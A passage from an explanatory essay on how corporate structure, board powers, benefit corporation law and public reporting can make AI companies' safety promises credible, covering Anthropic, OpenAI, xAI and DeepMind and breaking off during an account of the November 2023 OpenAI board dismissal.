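# Corporate structure, board vetoes and public reporting as backing for AI companies' safety promises

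## Why a company's safety promise needs backing, and what can back it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often promise to delay or withhold a system they judge too dangerous to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both made such promises and have changed how their companies work, partly to give outsiders a reason to believe them. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit still controls its business. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. Both businesses are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a public purpose and the people the company affects alongside the shareholders' financial interests. A committee at OpenAI can halt a release, and both companies publish reports on the risks of their models.

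Keeping such a promise can cost a great deal. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to a Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company attributes its revenue to new models. In its prospectus, the document that describes a business to investors before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, as quoted by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Anthropic would also still have large computing bills if it held a model back. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to press figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic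 Files Its S-1* (2026).

### The commitment problem

A company gives up almost nothing on the day it promises to hold back a dangerous model. The promise may even help it at once, by attracting recruits who want a careful employer or making officials more willing to trust it. The sacrifice comes later, when the model is ready and the safety team wants more time, and by then the company has already had those benefits. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a party has good reason to make a promise and later has good reason to break it. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. The words had no legal force, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning them.

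A simple condition describes when a company that looks only at money would keep its word:

p × L ≥ G

A company keeps its safety promise if the expected loss from breaking it, p times L, is at least as large as the gain, G. Here p is the probability that somebody notices the breach and punishes it, and L is the company's loss if it is caught, including fines, damages, lost customers and departing staff. G is whatever the company gains by breaking the promise, such as the extra revenue from releasing a model on time.

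Suppose, as an invented example, that releasing a model without the promised tests would earn a company an extra $2 billion, and getting caught would cost it $5 billion. If the chance of detection and punishment is 0.2, the expected loss is $1 billion, so breaking the promise pays. At 0.5, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, so the company does better to keep its word. The company breaks even when the chance equals the gain divided by the loss (G/L), here 0.4. A gain of $2 billion is plausible. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so a delay that lost it an eighth of that quarter's sales would reduce revenue by about $2.1 billion, and profit by less.

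The probability p is the chance that someone notices a breach multiplied by the chance that someone with the power to punish it then does so. Suppose that outsiders notice 80% of breaches but regulators and courts punish only 25% of those. Then p is 0.8 × 0.25, which is again 0.2. If better reporting exposed every breach but enforcement stayed the same, p would rise only to 0.25, still short of the 0.4 that the example requires.

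Timing also matters because the company gains from breaking its promise immediately, while the loss may come only after an investigation or a lawsuit. If managers value that later loss at 70 percent of its size, the promise fails even at p = 0.5, because the expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.7 × $5 billion = $1.75 billion, which is less than the gain.

The condition is incomplete, because many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake and a reckless release would trouble them even if nobody punished it. However, outsiders cannot reliably measure how much they care. A company is also unlikely to break a safety promise openly. It is more likely to conclude that the model is safe enough, based on evidence that experts can interpret in more than one way, and people who need the revenue may sincerely interpret it in favor of release. This lowers p, since an outsider cannot easily tell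 a breach from a judgment call.

### Two ways to back a promise

A company can give itself more reason to keep a safety promise by raising the chance that a breach leads to a loss (p) or the size of that loss (L). Reporting in public, exposing itself to lawsuits and accepting a regulator all do this. The company can also give the decision to someone who does not receive the gain from a breach (G), such as a trust, a nonprofit board or a committee.

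Both ideas are much older than the AI industry. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) set them out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, in an essay on how bargainers bind themselves. He begins his account of promises by noting that law textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling calls this right "the power to make a promise", because few would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they had no remedy afterwards, though in hindsight the right looks like a burden. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (2012) gives this power to every company formed under it.

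A company can also pledge its reputation, but Schelling points out that this works only if the audience can observe both the pledge and the outcome. He gives the example of the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 it announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others, but it had not yet settled what each country would otherwise receive. Nobody could check whether it had added or subtracted anything, and few found the plan believable. A developer that promises to delay a release "if necessary", without naming a date or a test, has much the same difficulty. Schelling also warns, writing about threats, that visible loopholes weaken a commitment, and he advises leaving as little room as possible for discretion. That advice is hard to follow in AI safety, where interpreting the evidence on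 a new model usually takes some judgment.

Schelling describes handing a decision to an agent who has instructions they cannot easily change, or incentives of their own. One of his examples is the division between a company's board and its management. The time lock on a bank vault serves a similar purpose, because a robber gains nothing by threatening a clerk who cannot open the door. But Schelling notes that the commitment adds little if everyone with an interest can go to the agent and negotiate a release.

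North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, applied this kind of reasoning to English kings, who had trouble borrowing because lenders could not make them repay. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, which the Crown did not repay until 1628. A king had some reason to protect his reputation, since he might want another loan. But in a war that threatened his survival, he cared more about the money in hand (a higher G in the condition above) and less about future loans (a lower L).

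After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could veto spending and audit the accounts, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. He also knew that his opponents had removed two kings within living memory. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast read as a sign that lenders now believed the king's promise to repay. War with France accounts for part of the increase, and historians still dispute how much 1688 itself changed (e.g. Cox, *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, 2012).

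Two features of the English settlement bear on AI companies. Parliament represented wealthy people, many of whom stood to lose if the king defaulted, so it had its own reasons to use its veto. A trustee without shares has no financial reason to approve a risky release, but also has no comparable personal stake in blocking one. Parliament also agreed to give the king enough tax revenue, which reduced his temptation to default. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, similarly recommends that before an AI company's board approves a launch, the finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customer obligations and pay. Anthropic could probably afford such a delay. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, by Mowshowitz's account. The pressure on it comes more from rivals and investors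 than from the risk of running out of money.

### Who decides what in a company

State law largely settles who may decide what inside a US company. Anthropic, like many large businesses, is a Delaware company. Its shareholders own it, and each share normally carries a vote and an economic right to part of the profits or sale price. Shareholders elect the board of directors. Under Delaware's current *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or directs those who do. In its account of that law, the State of Delaware lists hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. These executives, or managers, run the company from day to day under a chief executive. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty.

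A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with the state. It can create classes of shares with different rights, such as one with votes but no claim on profits and another with the reverse. It can also let one class elect particular directors, and under the Delaware Code, only holders of that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause. Anthropic relies on this through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds what Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls Class T stock. These shares earn nothing and carry no vote on matters put to shareholders as a whole, but they generally let the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board.

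An appointment power is the right to choose directors, and a veto is the right to stop a particular decision, such as the release of a model. Investors in young companies have long asked for both. As Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, venture capital firms typically take board seats, and their preferred shares often let them block certain major actions.

The difference matters most when time is short. A body with appointment power has some influence over everything the board does, but only through people who may disagree with it once in office. If it objects to tomorrow's release, it can only persuade the directors or replace them. A body with a veto can stop the release directly, but it may have no say over the budget or the choice of chief executive. Anthropic's structure includes some of both powers. Sharma notes that under the company's safety policy,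 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The Trust and the board must both explicitly approve in one case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose.

The Delaware Code also allows a board to delegate most of its powers over the business to a committee of directors, which could include the power to halt a release. If only a board resolution gives the committee that power, the board can ordinarily take it back with another resolution. A charter provision is harder to undo because changing it ordinarily requires a shareholder vote as well as a board resolution. The share of votes needed is called the amendment threshold.

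### Six questions about any safeguard

The strength of a safeguard depends on details of this kind, and six questions bring most of them out.

1. Who holds the power? A committee may advise on a release while the chief executive decides.

2. What exactly does it cover? Sharma asks who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. A right to elect directors answers none of these.

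3. What can its holders see? The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. Directors can therefore meet their legal duties while knowing only what managers tell them. Parliament's right to audit the king's accounts dealt with the same weakness.

4. What do they stand to gain or lose? In the invented example above, a director who owned 0.1 percent of the company would gain about $2 million if the early release added $2 billion to its value. A trustee without shares would gain nothing, but might still worry about losing the post.

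5. Who can remove the safeguard? Someone may be able to dismiss the people who hold the power, or to amend the document that grants it. A commitment has to be both observable and irreversible to work, according to Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*. Few corporate safeguards are strictly irreversible, so in practice the question is how many people must agree to end one.

6. Who can enforce it? If managers ignore a veto, somebody needs both the legal right to go to court and a reason to do so. At Anthropic, outside shareholders face a demanding threshold before they can enforce the Trust's terms, and Sharma observes that those who fall short of it depend on others to act.

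### Whether structure can bind a company

People who study these arrangements disagree about how well they can work. The companies that design them think they can work, and Anthropic says it created the Trust to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a reason to take the legal form seriously. He told Boston 25 News that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter aims to leave directors free to refuse such an offer, but it does not oblige them to. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the same outlet that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

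Sceptics expect investors and employees to prevail over formal powers. They can cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days under pressure from both groups, as Fan and Nguyen recount. A board in that position may destroy the company by using its power, since researchers can leave for a competitor. Some of the analysts whom Wang and Soni cite also doubt that any leading developer would slow down if that gave rivals an advantage. Another worry is the founders' power. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's new share structure as allowing the founders, together with employees, to overrule the Trust. The Los Angeles Times commentary complains that public shareholders will have no voice and must trust the founders to do right. Shareholders with little power are less able to demand an early release, which can help a safety promise, but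 they are also less able to object if the founders want one.

Others hold that internal structure can work only with outside law and verification. Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup, so that a company could not abolish it. Such a committee would still need information that managers did not control, and members with some reason to oppose management. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, objects to leaving the attorneys general of California and Delaware to judge whether OpenAI's plans fitted its mission. He argues that state attorneys general lack the resources and political will to hold such companies to account, and that enforcement would vary from state to state. He proposes a federal charter for leading AI developers, with Congress or another single authority reviewing their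 structure. Federal review would give a safety promise a better-funded enforcer, but would also make the promise depend on the priorities of whoever governs.

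## What benefit corporation law requires and who can enforce it

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, under *Public Benefit Corporations*. Ordinary company law governs a PBC except where these sections change it.

### What directors must do

A PBC has to name at least one public benefit in its charter. Section 362 defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Almost any cause qualifies, and companies' choices vary widely. The eyewear maker Warby Parker promotes vision and eye health, while the insurer Lemonade makes charitable giving a core feature of its policies, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*.

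Anthropic's charter of May 2026 commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the 2021 version aimed instead for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Neither version specifies a test or a dangerous capability that would stop a release. A director could cite the current wording to support waiting, or to support an early release on the grounds that humanity is safer with a careful developer in the lead.

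The main duty, in Section 365, is to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may help workers or the public only as a means of making the company more valuable to shareholders, while a PBC's directors may treat those interests as ends in themselves. But the statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so a board could compare $2 billion of extra revenue with a small chance of serious harm and lawfully decide either way. OpenAI's charter is stricter, requiring its directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

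A director who makes a balancing decision meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is easy to meet. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested, unless it would in a conventional company. Daniela Amodei, who chairs Anthropic's board, held about 241 million shares, counting certain options, at the end of September 2026, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At a share price of $83, that stake would be worth about $20 billion, and a 1 percent rise would add $200 million. She could still ordinarily count as disinterested when the board decides whether to release a model.

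Directors also face little personal financial risk. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance by a PBC director without a conflict of interest counts as neither for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. A company that wanted to make its promise more costly to break could therefore state in its charter that such a failure counts as disloyalty or bad faith.

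Directors must weigh the public benefit, but they do not have to achieve it. Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, by the Los Angeles Times commentary's count, and warns that the company cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Such warnings are routine in prospectuses, but this one also describes the legal position accurately.

### The statement to shareholders

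At least once every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement has to include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board therefore chooses the goals and the standards, and the company assesses its own performance. An AI developer could choose the number of safety papers it publishes as its standard and truthfully report success, without mentioning that it had shortened the tests on its latest model.

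The company does not have to publish the statement or let anyone check it, though Section 366 allows the charter or bylaws to require publication, more frequent statements, or certification by an outside body. Some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that reviews social and environmental practices. A publicly traded company could hardly keep its statement private, since anyone can buy a share and receive it. Readers would still have only the company's own account of its conduct, so publication would not help them detect a breach that the company left out.

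### Joining and leaving

Until 2020, the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required a conventional company to get the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC, and a PBC also needed a two-thirds vote to leave the form. When the Delaware General Assembly created the form, it also gave shareholders appraisal rights if their company converted. Appraisal lets a shareholder who objects to a change demand cash for their shares at a fair value set by a court, which could be expensive for a company with many unhappy shareholders.

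The legislature removed both rules in 2020. Section 363 now contains only a ban on certain mergers between PBCs and nonprofits, so a company can become a PBC or cease to be one through an ordinary charter amendment, which requires a board resolution and approval by a majority of the voting stock. The software company Veeva Systems, which listed as a conventional company in 2013, converted to a PBC in 2021, according to Boston 25 News.

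Easier entry probably attracts more companies, but letting them leave more easily weakens each company's commitment. Shareholders with just over a third of the votes could once stop a company from giving up benefit corporation status, but now they need half. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter. At Anthropic, the founders' company holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so the founders could reach a simple majority on their own, and it matters a great deal whose additional consent the charter requires.

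### Who can sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The $2 million figure therefore applies to any listed company with a market value above $100 million.

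In May 2026, when Anthropic was still private and valued at $965 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $19.3 billion. Listing reduces the required stake to $2 million. At $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares, so a hundred people with 241 shares each could meet the threshold together. A developer that stays private remains under the full 2% rule, which few holders other than founders and very large investors could meet at a valuation like Anthropic's.

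| | Required stake | Cost at a $965 billion valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | 2% of outstanding shares | about $19.3 billion |
| Listed company | the lesser of 2% and $2 million of stock | $2 million |

The 2020 amendments also extended these limits to more kinds of lawsuit. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), section 367 was headed "Derivative suits". In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Today the threshold applies to any action to enforce the balancing duty, including one that shareholders bring in their own name. Shareholders who sue derivatively must also meet Delaware's other conditions, including having owned shares when the disputed decision was made. So a campaigner generally could not buy $2 million of stock after a reckless release and then bring a derivative suit over it.

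Shareholders who meet the threshold may still see no reason to sue. A lawsuit that forced Anthropic to delay a model would cost the plaintiffs legal fees and could lower the value of their shares. The most likely plaintiffs are shareholders with a charitable purpose. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. If people independent of the company managed that fund, they could meet either threshold and might have a reason to sue.

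The people the purpose is meant to protect cannot sue over how directors balance competing interests. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person based on that person's interest in the public benefit or on how the company's conduct affects them. Someone harmed by an AI system might still have another kind of claim against the company, such as one for a defective product. The eight sections do not assign enforcement to a regulator or an attorney general.

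### The first court ruling

For thirteen years, no Delaware court addressed the fiduciary duties of a PBC's directors, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Etsy, the online marketplace, gave legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017, CNA reports. In 2026, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, issued the first such ruling. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed a suit by shareholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

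In January 2025 MPower was short of cash, and its debt terms required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of the month. Two investment funds, which already owned about a quarter of its stock and were owed nearly $109 million, offered it $20 million. In return they wanted the right to convert their debt into shares at a price eventually set at $2.25, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round in 2021. Conversion would raise their holding to nearly 85%.

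The board appointed a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal, and the committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected in writing and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. A group with nearly 30% of the stock then sued, arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

If MPower had been a conventional company, the plaintiffs could have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision. Under *Revlon*, directors who sell control of a company must seek the best price reasonably available, and judges examine the sale more closely than an ordinary business decision. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to put price first, because that would conflict with the requirement to balance. He thought courts might still review a PBC's sale more closely, by asking whether the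 directors' balancing was reasonable, but he did not need to decide the question.

Cook dismissed the case under the protection in section 365. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they would have had to allege that it failed to inform itself about all three interests, but their complaint covered only the shareholders' money. They argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing, but Cook found this argument too late and unsupported. He noted that they had not used their right as shareholders to request company records. He compared the "ordinary, sound judgment" test to the rule against corporate waste, under which a plaintiff can win only if the company received essentially nothing in return. The claim that the two funds had assisted a breach also failed, because there was no underlying breach.

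Shareholders who challenged the release of a dangerous AI model under the same rules would almost certainly lose if the directors had read the safety team's findings, discussed the risk to the public and had no conflict of interest, even if most experts thought the release was a mistake. The shareholders would have a better chance if company records showed that the board never asked about safety. The duty therefore gives directors a reason to request safety evidence and record that they considered it, but much less reason to act on it.

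The ruling also protects a cautious board. If Anthropic's directors withheld a profitable model after studying its risks, shareholders who sued over the lost revenue would face the same hurdles. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that a PBC board acting in an informed and disinterested way should have "significant protection and flexibility". However, the decision comes from a trial court, which Delaware's Supreme Court can overrule. Nobody in the case asked the judge to put the mission ahead of money, so how a court would treat such a suit remains unknown.

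### How xAI dropped the status

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Peterson first reported this in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*. The company's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law requires a yearly assessment by an outsider and a published report. Delaware law is less strict and requires neither outside review nor publication.

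xAI ended its benefit status on May 9, 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission. xAI made no announcement, and a year later outsiders still believed that it was a benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) listed it as one in early May 2025. Musk's own lawyer, Marc Toberoff, described xAI in a court filing that month as "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk", according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carries news.

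The change became widely known later in 2025, when CNBC reported it from records at Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had found the filings. According to a summary of the CNBC report on Dailymotion, xAI never published the impact reports expected of a benefit corporation, and the group accused it of using the status for publicity.

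xAI did not return to the form when it merged with Musk's social network X. After it gave up the status, the company also began running gas turbines at its new data center in Memphis, in disregard of pollution rules by MEXC's account. The order of events does not show that one decision led to the other. A board that still had a duty to balance might have approved the turbines as well, and xAI's shareholders had little reason to sue over them.

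The missing reports are stronger evidence, because xAI apparently failed to publish them while it was still a benefit corporation, and no shareholder is known to have gone to court over it. Critics also complain that Nevada law shields companies from their shareholders, so a Delaware company might have met more resistance. But Delaware's PBC rules would not have required xAI to announce its exit either. Anyone can request a company's charter from the state, as the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman did with Anthropic's in Delaware, but an exit could go unnoticed until someone asks. A listed company would find it much harder to leave quietly, because federal securities rules require it to disclose changes to its charter.

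### Whether permission is enough

A PBC's board "shall" balance the three interests, so the law's text is somewhat stronger than critics commonly suggest when they say the form permits good conduct without requiring it. In practice, though, the law requires little more than an honest process, and a board that follows one may choose profit every time. xAI's experience suggests that a company may neglect even the reporting without being sued.

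Defenders reply that permission is valuable when shareholders press for profit, as in Stavros Gadinis's example of the Twitter sale. Cook's ruling supports them by confirming that a PBC's directors may turn down the highest bid to benefit the public. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), there had been almost no case law on what such directors owe shareholders in a sale. An AI developer that is a PBC could now be much more confident that it may legally refuse to sell itself to a careless rival.

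How much the permission to weigh the public's interest adds depends on the decision. Directors of a conventional company can already delay a model for three months by arguing that a disaster would ruin the business, and courts rarely second-guess such judgments. They would find it harder to justify shelving a very profitable model for good if the likely victims were outsiders and the company would lose little. The PBC form makes the most difference when the public's interest and the shareholders' interest clearly diverge, as they do in this case and in a sale of the company, and safety promises may also matter most in such cases.

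Benefit corporation law lets Anthropic's directors put other interests ahead of shareholders', so they cannot claim, as executives at a conventional company can, that the law leaves them no choice. The company has also warned investors that its board may not resolve conflicts in their favor. Employees and journalists can hold the directors to that warning even where a court would not.

Directors face pressure from competitors and shareholders as well as from lawsuits. Sarah Kreps asks whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, will lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their guardrails. A legal right to be cautious would not bring back customers who had left for a rival. Shareholders in a PBC also normally elect its directors, and Delaware's statute does not stop an impatient majority from replacing a cautious board with one that strikes the balance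 differently. The new directors would have the same legal protection as the old ones. A company that wants its directors to use their freedom on the public's behalf has to let someone other than its investors choose them.

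## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the dismissal of November 2023

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried for years to put its technology beyond its owner's sole control. In the year before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google's summary of an account in the magazine *1843*. The contract stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the laboratory might create, roughly a system that can do most work better than people. This account relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Outsiders did not know who sat on the ethics board, though all three founders were rumored to be members.

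DeepMind's founders also wanted a new legal structure for the laboratory, and their proposals included one that nonprofit groups use. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, but senior Google executives would fill most of the seats.

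Those executives worked for the company that would profit from the technology they reviewed. DeepMind's founders had their best chance to bargain before Google bought the company in 2014, while they could still refuse to sell. Afterwards they had little to offer Google in exchange for independence except staying in their jobs. OpenAI's founders began with a nonprofit, so they had no owner to persuade.

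### From nonprofit to capped profit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. State attorneys general can enforce that purpose, and Frazier describes the arrangement as effectively a contract with California and Delaware. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still gave its mission as building AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

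In 2018 OpenAI published the "OpenAI Charter", a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

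The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival dealt with a real danger, that two careful developers might race each other and both skip safety work. But the promise depended on whether the rival shared OpenAI's values and how likely it was to succeed, and OpenAI would judge both. If outside experts put the rival's chances at 55 percent and OpenAI's managers put them at 45, nobody could prove the managers wrong, and OpenAI could go on competing. Schelling warned against this kind of loophole. The Charter also did not name anyone who could demand that OpenAI stop.

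OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause, though it kept citing it for years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) lists it among the features of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. By then Altman (2026) had set out a newer list, *Our principles*, which omits the promise. He writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

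By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, which donors were unlikely to give. They set up OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could take investors' money and offer employees a stake. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company, because investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed limit and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

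OpenAI gave investors clear notice of all this in a large purple box at the start of their paperwork. They signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. The operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". A later version warned that the company might never make a profit and advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. The campaign Not For Private Gain, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring plans, points out that OpenAI advertised the "primacy of the mission" on its website.

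As written, these terms were stricter than benefit corporation law, which only requires directors to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. An investor who sued OpenAI for delaying a profitable product would have had a very weak case. But no such agreement could make the investor put in more money the next year, and OpenAI expected to need much more.

### What the profit cap did to incentives

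OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

| Value of the stake without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

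*Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that OpenAI capped returns to avoid an incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. A hypothetical case shows how the cap could help. Suppose the stake in the example would be worth $1.2 billion without a cap, so the investor is due the full $1 billion with it. A rushed release has an even chance of raising the stake's uncapped value to $3 billion or making it worthless. Without a cap, the investor would favor the release, because its expected value is $1.5 billion. With the cap, the investor should oppose it, because it would replace a certain $1 billion with an even chance of $1 billion or nothing, worth $500 million on average.

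The effect disappears when the stake is small. If the same stake is worth $40 million, and the rushed release has an even chance of raising it to $100 million or wiping it out, the expected value is $50 million with or without the cap, so the investor still favors the gamble. A 100-fold cap therefore restrained investors only after enormous success. Until then, OpenAI faced much the same commercial pressure as any startup. OpenAI could also change the terms, and according to press reports in 2023, it had altered the rules so that the cap would rise over time. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced capped returns with what OpenAI's *Our structure* calls conventional equity, in which all stockholders share proportionally in any growth.

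### The safety board and the release in India

Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so OpenAI needed a way to influence releases it did not carry out itself. In 2021 the two companies established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), they agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or a later deployment in a product. Microsoft added that it had used the process on several frontier models and had set up the board well before any law required one.

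In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it. US lawmakers Warren and Trahan wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied this and reversed itself only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

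Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the incident at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She did not consider the model very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its safety process before more powerful models arrived. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI's lawyers also got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

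No harm came to light from the Indian test, so it is weak evidence of how the two companies would have treated a model they thought dangerous. It does show that the board was in a weak position, because Microsoft both helped run the review and controlled the search engine, and so could release the model before the review and explain afterwards. Nobody outside the two companies had the right to enforce the review or to know that Microsoft had skipped it.

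OpenAI's directors also learned of important releases late. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in 2021, told the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. The board had the legal power to stop the launch, but its members could hardly use that power without knowing about the launch beforehand.

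### The dismissal, day by day

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority required four votes, so the outside directors needed one insider's vote to remove Altman.

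Sutskever gave them that vote. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for around a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He collected some seventy pages of internal Slack messages to argue that Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI. He sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages because he feared Altman's reaction, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, which draws on the *New Yorker* investigation. Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision, Newsday reports.

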